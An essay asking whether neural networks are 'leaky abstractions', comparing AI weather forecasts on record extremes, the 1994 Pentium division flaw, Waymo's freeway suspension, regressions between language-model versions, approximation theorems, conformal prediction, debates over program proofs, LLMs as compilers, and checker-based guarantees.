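This looks like a clear case of a network failing outside its training data. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes a co-author who described it as a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly. But other researchers soon challenged this interpretation, and I think their objections hold up reasonably well.

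One objection is that the AI models' training discouraged extreme forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees. A forecast of 35 has the smallest average squared error, but if someone looks only at the days that reached 40, it is always 5 degrees too low. One of the three AI models, GraphCast, was trained to minimise squared error, so its forecasts of records should be too moderate even if it has learned the weather perfectly. The other two were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median of the possible temperatures and so also discourages extremes. HRES calculates one possible future, which may be extreme. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting events by outcome can mislead and added other checks, which also favoured HRES.

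Another objection is that Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather they were trained on, but scored HRES against its own analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for 2020, scoring all the models against the same reference each time. Two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat them when the reference was its own analysis. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better with either reference.

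In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to every model before scoring it. After correction, two of the AI models were the most informative about extremes in most cases, even at record levels. The correction used the same data as the scoring, so this result shows what information the forecasts contained, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

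#### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem of the single number by producing an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible futures. Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (June 2026) that Zhang's group suspected ensembles would have similar trouble with records. Two studies in October found otherwise for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on the heat records of 2022, using forecasts made half a day to five days ahead. They also tested the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

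| Forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error on records (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 |

London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022. Twelve hours earlier, every member of the physics ensemble still forecast too low a temperature, while the AI ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

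The figures in the table use the European Centre's analysis as the truth, and both AI models had trained partly on it. With ERA5 as the truth, most of their advantage disappears. The two references differ on when records happened. ERA5 has 622,799 for that year and the analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. At the stations, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the records entirely, and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. The AI models still did better, but a user who read only the table would expect far fewer misses than this check found. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a forecast for a grid square can't match every station in it.

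Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles scored 18–34% better overall than the physics ensemble at forecasting heat records two days ahead. For one of them, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement came from correctly giving records a low probability when none occurred. When a record did occur, its error was about 3% larger than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but most people who ask whether a network can predict unprecedented heat want to know whether it can forecast the records that do occur.

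Results for wind are weaker. In Van Velthoven's test, some AI ensembles lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer ranges, and one small model was worse throughout. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 located tropical cyclones better than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it usually underestimated their strongest winds. ERA5, which it was trained on, also underestimates them. Its developers had then trained it further on the European Centre's analysis, which has stronger winds, but its wind forecasts still resembled ERA5. This is a clear behaviour leak, because a user has to know which data the network was trained on and what was wrong with them to interpret its wind forecasts.

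Knowing that a forecast comes from a neural network isn't enough to tell how well it will handle unprecedented weather. A local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data, which might be why one of the older AI models predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well. The physics models rest on sound equations, but no theorem guarantees their forecasts, and the raw ensemble was badly overconfident about heat until someone corrected it with statistics from past errors. The physics models' main advantage is that meteorologists can say which approximation is likely to be at fault, which helps them fix the model but doesn't improve tomorrow's forecast.

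### The Pentium division flaw

Exact methods can also have failures that appear only in use. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

The chip divided much as people do on paper, by guessing one digit of the answer at a time. At each step it looked up a guess of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 in a table, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from what was left, multiplied the remainder by four and went on. A guess can be slightly wrong, because later ones can make up for it. But they can only make up for so much. The largest amount that all the later guesses together can remove is

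$$2\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \cdots\right) = \frac{2}{3}$$

of the divisor. The method is therefore correct as long as each guess leaves a remainder no larger than that, and a complete table ensures this. It is the same kind of argument as the invariant for binary search.

The Pentium's table had 2,048 possible entries, according to *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a magazine report from December 1994. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examines the chip itself, finds that a mathematical mistake in defining the table removed 16 entries, not the five that Intel is usually said to have left out by accident. Eleven of the 16 made no difference. At the other five, the chip read 0 where it needed 2, and the remainder was then too large for any later guess to repair.

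Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, came across the flaw while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He ran the calculation on several computers, and the results from a Pentium didn't match. After months of ruling out other causes, he traced the difference to the chip, which gave the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441 incorrectly after the eighth digit. He told Intel, then wrote to other people about it in October 1994. Intel's testers had already found the flaw in May.

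For random numbers, about one division in nine billion went wrong. By the rule of three, a tester would need 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A Pentium that did nothing but divide could get through nine billion in about 75 minutes, so the whole test would take about four hours. The tester could easily notice an error, because multiplying the answer by the divisor should give back the original number. In the example above, the product is off by 256.

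Measuring test coverage might not have helped. Designers who believe the chip can never reach certain entries have no reason to write tests for them, and a tester who runs every entry that exists will still report full coverage.

It was much harder to say how often an ordinary user would see an error. Intel estimated once in 27,000 years for a typical spreadsheet user, while IBM, which sold competing chips, estimated once in 24 days for a heavy user. The two companies assumed different amounts of calculation and different numbers to divide. Numbers in spreadsheets aren't random, so a failure rate measured on random numbers doesn't carry over to them. This is a distribution shift in a classical tool. The magazine was probably right that the flaw was harmless for most users, but it wasn't harmless for Nicely.

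The Pentium flaw violated an assumption about the table, which was part of the trusted base of every program that divided on that chip. The theorem about division still held. The flaw is therefore a machine leak, and it would also have affected a neural network running on the same chip. Unlike with a network's failures, once people knew about the flaw they could say exactly which divisions were wrong, why they were wrong and how large the error could be.

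### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a section of Route 101 closed for construction. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department found that Waymo's freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

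Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, though California's order applied only within the state. Waymo had offered them in five of its areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

According to Waymo's own analyses, the same cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That average covers millions of miles of almost entirely ordinary driving, so a few dangerous mistakes in closed lanes would hardly change it. These mistakes wouldn't have counted at all, since Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries. Regulators were responding to the risk to road workers.

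Construction zones are ordinary, and Waymo's engineers had certainly thought of them, but nobody can list in advance every way that cones, signs, workers and parked trucks can be arranged. Human drivers also meet new arrangements, yet they usually recognise a closed road even when the markings are odd.

The public accounts don't identify the part that failed, so the suspension is evidence about complicated systems that contain neural networks, not about networks alone. A driving system also has cameras and other sensors, maps, hand-written rules, route-planning software and people who can help remotely. A closure missing from a map could put a car in the wrong lane even if its network recognised every cone. Classical software in such a system would face the same endless variety of roadworks.

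### Repairing a failure

The freeway ban followed an earlier one. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in May, and the company took corrective steps, but according to the department the problem came back. No public source explains why, and the later incidents may have had a different cause. Still, a repair to a system like this is hard to check because engineers can test only the construction zones they think of.

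Intel's repair was comparatively easy to check. Engineers filled in the missing table entries, and anyone who understands the division method can verify that each entry now leaves a small enough remainder. The mistake cost Intel $475 million because chips already sold couldn't be changed, but there was no doubt about what the new ones would do. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann soon went further, producing a machine-checked proof that the division program in a rival chip from AMD was correct.

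A table is easy to repair because its entries are independent. A correction to one affects only the divisions that read it. In a network, the same weights contribute to many answers. Suppose someone corrects the output for an input x with a small training step, which moves every weight in proportion to the gradient at x. The output for another input x′ then changes by about

$$\Delta f(x') \approx c\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

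Here c is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. For two different entries of a table, the sum is zero because no weight appears in both gradients. For two inputs to a network, the sum is almost never exactly zero, so correcting one answer slightly changes nearly all the others. Most of these changes are harmless, but some make a right answer wrong.

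Programmers call this a regression, and neural network researchers call each lost answer a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small open language models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The table shows the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong, with the lowest and highest values across the five updates.

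| Test | Correct answers lost | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6–23.6% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2–55.2% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 10.1–14.0% | +2.2 to +15.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10.4–25.4% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7–29.3% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 29.4–47.2% | +1.1 to +7.6 |

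In one question, a teacher has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is what you get by counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. The most extreme case was an update of Mistral, which got 248 of the 449 MATH questions that the earlier version had answered correctly wrong, although its overall score rose slightly.

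Some of these numbers overstate the problem. The models did little better than guessing on GPQA, so many of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu ran each model once per question, and the lowest figure for GSM8K, 2.6%, is about the share of answers that changed in Xin and colleagues' test when only the server load changed. A new version is also a much bigger change than a repair, so a small correction should disturb fewer answers, and larger models may be steadier. But losses of 10% or more on short programs are too large to attribute to guessing, and a higher average doesn't help a user whose program stopped working.

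One precaution is to keep the old model and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending the old model 10% of the questions. Choosing them by the best signal, which differed from case to case, recovered between 29% and 40% of the lost answers. This clearly raised the overall score in only one case, by 1.8 points, or three problems on that test. In the other two, going back to the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered.

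Another approach is to train the new model to keep the old one's answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) does this for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Each new category tends to shrink the margin by which the right label outscores the others, so a slight change can flip an old answer. Protecting the old margins prevents many flips but can make the network worse at the new categories. To compensate, the method needs a second network, trained separately on all the categories, old and new.

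Ordinary programs have regressions too, and Bloch's faulty repair for C shows that even a one-line correction can be wrong. But if developers have a proof about a program, or about a network like those in ACAS Xu, they can recheck it after a change. For most networks they can only rerun their tests, which will miss any new errors on inputs the tests don't cover.

The quickest repairs don't change the network. Waymo ended its freeway rides with a rule about where its cars may go, and it could check the rule without retraining anything. Such rules work when people can describe the situations to avoid. "No freeways" is easy to state but rules out a lot of useful driving. A rule against only the construction zones that Waymo's cars would misread would exclude much less, but someone would have to know which zones those are to write it.

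## Whether missing guarantees count as leaks

A typical neural network doesn't necessarily leak more than exact multiplication just because people can prove less about it. In classical computing, Bentley had a proof of his binary search, but the limits of 32-bit numbers leaked through anyway. Reverse Cuthill–McKee, by contrast, apparently didn't leak even while it lacked a guarantee. It renumbers the unknowns in a large system of equations so that solving it takes less memory, and it does this by reversing the numbering from an older method. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how programmers knew from experience that the reversed numbering was far better, years before anyone could prove it.

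The missing proof did little harm partly because renumbering the equations doesn't change their solution, so on an unlucky problem the program would have been slow but still correct. With a network used to detect tumours, there is no guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Can a tool without a specification leak?

One defence of neural networks is that a leak is a broken guarantee, so a tool that comes with no guarantees can't leak. Spolsky writes of IP that "nobody promises that your data will arrive", so losing a message breaks no guarantee. TCP does guarantee delivery, and it leaks when a severed cable stops a message from arriving. On this view, a neural network without a specification would be like IP: it might be unreliable, or undefined on some inputs, but it wouldn't be leaky.

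The defence that an abstraction cannot leak if it comes with no guarantees is too broad. Adding 100 and 101 in a signed byte gives −55, which is a leak if the manual describes ordinary addition. By this reasoning, the manufacturer could stop the leak by withdrawing the manual, even though users would be no better off.

The usual reply is that users rely on an implied promise. A hospital that buys software for recognising tumours expects it to recognise tumours, even if the contract doesn't guarantee that it will. When the software misses one, the staff may have to investigate details it was supposed to spare them, such as which scanners the training images came from, or whether the network had learned to read a hospital's mark on the image instead of the lung.

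The reply works for products sold for a purpose, but it is weaker for weights that a researcher posts online without saying what they are good for. It can also be unclear what an implied promise covers. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "recognises tumours" covers a phone photograph of an X-ray, and so about whether a mistake on one is a leak. If a tumour is invisible in the picture, missing it isn't a leak, because knowing how the software works would not have helped.

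### The function a network really computes

Another defence is that the network did nothing wrong. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* treats machine-learning systems as mathematical objects instead of physical causes. On this view, a network with fixed weights is a function f, and apart from rounding, it returns exactly f(x) for every input x. If it calls a dog a cat, that is the correct value of f. The mistake was to use f in place of t, the function that gives every picture its right label. The leak would then be in the substitution, which fails on the set of inputs

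$$E = \{x : f(x) \neq t(x)\}.$$

This seems right, but it is equally true of the signed byte, which correctly computes a wrapped-round sum. The leak comes from using that sum in place of the ordinary one. Here E consists of the pairs whose ordinary sum is below −128 or above 127, which is 16,384 of the 65,536 possible pairs, or a quarter. Many image classifiers have a lower error rate than that. A programmer can still use the byte safely, because one comparison shows whether a sum is in range. For the classifier, nobody knows how to describe E except by listing the failures found so far.

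For photographs, people know the values of t only on the pictures that someone has labelled, and can get more only by labelling more. Yet the preprint that kripken discusses counts t among the things people know about a network.

### What the universal approximation theorem promises

A defender might reply that a network can get as close to t as anyone likes, and cite the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989. Take any continuous function t on a bounded range of inputs (including the range's end points) and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a network f with one hidden layer such that

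$$|f(x) - t(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the range.}$$

With one input and ReLUs, the network is easy to build. Mark some points on the graph of t, join them with straight lines, and use one ReLU for each change of slope. For t(x) = x² between 0 and 1, with points at 0, ½ and 1, this gives

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

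It is exact at the three points and never off by more than 1/16 in between. With n equal pieces the largest error is 1/(4n²), so five pieces bring it down to 0.01. A network that can square can also multiply, because

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Networks can multiply numbers within a fixed range to any desired accuracy. But unlike arbitrary-precision software, a ReLU network can't multiply them exactly, because its graph is made of flat pieces and the graph of xy is curved.

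The theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. At x = 10, the small network above gives 14.5 instead of 100. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a network of reasonable size. Cutting each of the 784 inputs of a small greyscale picture into five pieces would make about 10⁵⁴⁸ cells. Some functions need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

Most importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the network. The construction above uses the values of t at points chosen for the purpose, whereas a training program has only the examples that someone collected. A commenter on *deep learning is function approximation* similarly argues that theories of why networks learn well would still need a proof that "Gradient Descent tends to find it in practice". (Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights.) No such proof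 is possible for the imaging problems that Colbrook, Antun and Hansen constructed, because a good network exists but no training algorithm can reliably find it.

Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, but people don't treat this as a reason to trust a particular polynomial fitted to data.

### Promises about averages

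A network's maker can also make a weaker promise and keep it. In conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, the network returns a list of answers instead of one. Suppose it gives a probability to each possible diagnosis:

1. Take 99 labelled X-rays that the network didn't train on, and note the probability it gave to the right diagnosis for each.
2. Sort these 99 numbers from highest to lowest, and keep the 90th as a threshold.
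3. For a new X-ray, list every diagnosis with a probability at or above the threshold.

If the new X-ray comes from the same source, its correct diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it lands in the first 90, which puts it on the list. The proof, which ignores ties, works for any network, but a bad network will produce long lists.

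This is a real guarantee, and a wrong list for one patient doesn't break it, since it allows one in ten to be wrong. But it covers only the average, so if 1% of the X-rays are blurred, it can hold even if the list is wrong for every blurred one. At a clinic whose old scanner blurs many X-rays, the condition about the source fails, and the staff need to know where the 99 X-rays came from. A condition like this is harder to check than whether a sum fits in a byte.

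Classical tools can make promises about probability too. De Millo and colleagues mention Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime. Each round of the test makes a calculation with a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of a mistake is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}.$$

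This probability comes from the test's own random choices, so the guarantee applies to every number separately, even one that an opponent chose to make the test fail. The guarantee about X-rays depends on which patients are X-rayed. Running more rounds of Rabin's test gives more certainty about a single number, but repeating the diagnosis of a single blurred X-ray does not make it more reliable.

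### What a proof settles about a real program

De Millo and colleagues doubted that proofs could establish much even about ordinary programs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result, and that a proof alone isn't enough. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, so this process could never start. They also argued that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so someone has to translate one into the other without a proof. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge engineers do, rather than perfection.

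The journal printed replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only try a theorem on some diagrams, and thought that a program without an argument for its correctness was like a conjecture. W. D. Maurer said that people can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. De Millo and colleagues answered that their critics were confusing algorithms with programs. They said people might enjoy thinking about Maurer's eleven-line sorting program, but not about the report-writing software in a company's accounting system. They also saw no objective evidence that proof was as effective as informal testing.

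In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complains that the paper he was answering set a sensible engineering approach against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that while Harry Lewis was editing a collection of classic papers, a colleague of his objected to the same paper's "polemical overreach".

The argument about reading is much weaker now. Proof kernels check proofs that no person will ever read, and the Csmith experiments on CompCert are the kind of evidence that De Millo and colleagues said was missing. Time is also much less of an obstacle. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need 132,800 hours to translate a 166-page OpenAI paper into a computer-checkable form. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. De Millo and colleagues'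 point about informal requirements remains much stronger, and Maurer largely conceded it.

Fetzer, who saw programs as causal models of algorithms, went further in *Program verification*, writing that complete reliability through proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy (1985) took the opposite view that a program is "a mathematical object" and called debugging a "mathematical disgrace". In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) argued against the claim that verification is impossible by pointing out that if a specification is always true, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. This refutes the claim as Ladkin stated it, but the proof has no practical use because such a specification requires nothing of the program.

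Fetzer's distinction is most useful here for making the comparison fair. Comparing a theorem about multiplication with a network running on somebody's phone is misleading. Multiplication and the network both depend on a chip when they run, and the software for either could in principle have a machine-checked proof. The large difference is that a photograph classifier lacks the precise specification that multiplication has.

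Many ordinary programs lack a neat specification too. De Millo and colleagues give the example of the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. It would be odd to call that program an exact mathematical tool, but somebody decided on each rate, and a clerk can settle a disputed payslip by looking up the rule. No such rule exists for settling a disagreement between a network and a radiologist about a shadow on a lung.

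### Are language models a new layer of abstraction?

Programmers are having a similar argument about language models that write code. Programming languages freed people from thinking about processor instructions, and perhaps English can now free them from thinking about programming languages. The model would then be a layer of abstraction, like a compiler.

duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes a 2025 article by the software author Martin Fowler, who could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs. Fowler calls language models a "non-deterministic abstraction", because the same prompt may produce a different program next time. lelanthran (2026), in *Are LLMs a Higher Level of Abstraction?*, concludes that they aren't a higher level at all, since each earlier layer turned a given input into one definite output. lelanthran adds that the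 output may contain things nobody asked for. A test that looks for a working to-do list will pass even if the program also publishes the user's passwords.

Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that blaming nondeterminism is a mistake. If a compiler picked at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value, its output would differ every time, but the program would still do what the source code says. A language model that always gave the same answer would be no more trustworthy than it is now. The difference is that a compiler works from a language with a defined meaning. Java's specification runs to 892 pages, and if a program doesn't behave as specified, someone can report a bug. "LLMs make no promises", Vando writes. The argument is convincing. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) stresses determinism more, but also bases its case on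 the requirement that a compiler preserve the meaning of the source code.

Keles considers a hypothetical model that never makes anything up. Under its contract, the C function malloc returns either a block of memory at least as large as the program requested or a value that signals failure. The request "give me a note-taking app" has no such contract, and an enormous number of programs would satisfy it. The model has to decide how to store the notes and handle errors. The user may discover only later that one of these decisions was unsuitable, even though the model followed the request perfectly.

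However, demanding a complete specification before every project would be unreasonable. In Joshi and Fowler's *Conversation* (2025), Unmesh Joshi describes the first specification as "at best a hypothesis", because programmers learn what they need partly by writing the code. He would let a model generate code freely once a project has stable, well-named parts, because the words in a prompt then have a settled meaning. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) suggests designing a small formal language for one subject and having the model translate English into it, so that the formal version becomes the reference for what the system should do.

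Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that programmers trust the major compilers even though they have bugs and no correctness proofs. When someone reports a bug, the developers can find the faulty code, repair it and add a test that detects the bug if it returns. Nobody can yet trace a model's mistake to the responsible weights in this way. Eline's explanation of programmers' trust probably fits everyday experience better than one based on proofs, because most people who rely on a compiler have never seen a theorem about it but do expect that someone can fix it.

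### Letting a checker make the promise

Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, is more optimistic, because computing has a long record of getting dependable results from undependable parts. TCP, for example, makes a mostly reliable connection out of IP. Haldar proposes doing the same with generated code by running it and comparing the result with what the programmer intended. Running a program on a few inputs is only a test, but for some tasks a checker can do better:

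1. The network proposes an answer y to the problem x.
2. A verified program checks whether y meets a stated condition R(x, y).
3. If it does, the user gets the answer. If it doesn't, the network tries again or the system reports failure.

Every answer that reaches the user then meets the condition, and we can prove this without referring to the network. For example, Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. If a network proposes the factors 641 and 6,700,417, one exact multiplication shows that Fermat was wrong, however the network found them.

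A system that reruns a network until its output passes a check guarantees the user either an acceptable answer or none. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the system needs 100 attempts on average. If the network makes the same mistake every time, the system will never finish. The check also has to be complete. If a checker for sorted lists only tests whether the output is in increasing order, it will accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of any list, so it also has to test whether the output contains the same numbers as the input.

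This arrangement has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, so nobody has to read the proof itself.

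The other 55%, or roughly 400 manuscripts, depend on people to read them, much as De Millo and colleagues described. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign in the middle of a formal proof normally makes the next step fail, so the kernel rejects the proof. The same error is more dangerous in the theorem's statement, because the kernel may then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

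The table shows how far a checker can help with different tasks.

| Task | What a program can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | The product of the factors | Nothing, once it accepts |
| Proving a theorem | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Writing code for a formal specification | A proof that the code meets it | Whether the specification is what users want |
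| Planning a delivery route under 100 km | The stops and the total distance | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Forecasting tomorrow's temperature | The measurement, a day later | The forecast at the time someone needs it |
| Finding a tumour in an X-ray | Little beyond the form of the answer | Whether there is a tumour |

In the first four rows, people can state what an acceptable answer is, and a program can test for it before anyone acts on the answer. A network is useful there because finding an answer can be far harder than checking one. The difficulty of checking depends on the exact claim. Adding up the distances proves that a route is short enough, but proving that it is the shortest may need a long argument about all the other routes.

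In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker welcomes verified software wherever it performs best but expects some tasks to be left to machine learning. Recognising tumours is probably one of them. A biopsy can settle some cases, but only after a doctor has decided the patient needs one. A second network could check the first, but the hospital would then need a reason to trust the second.
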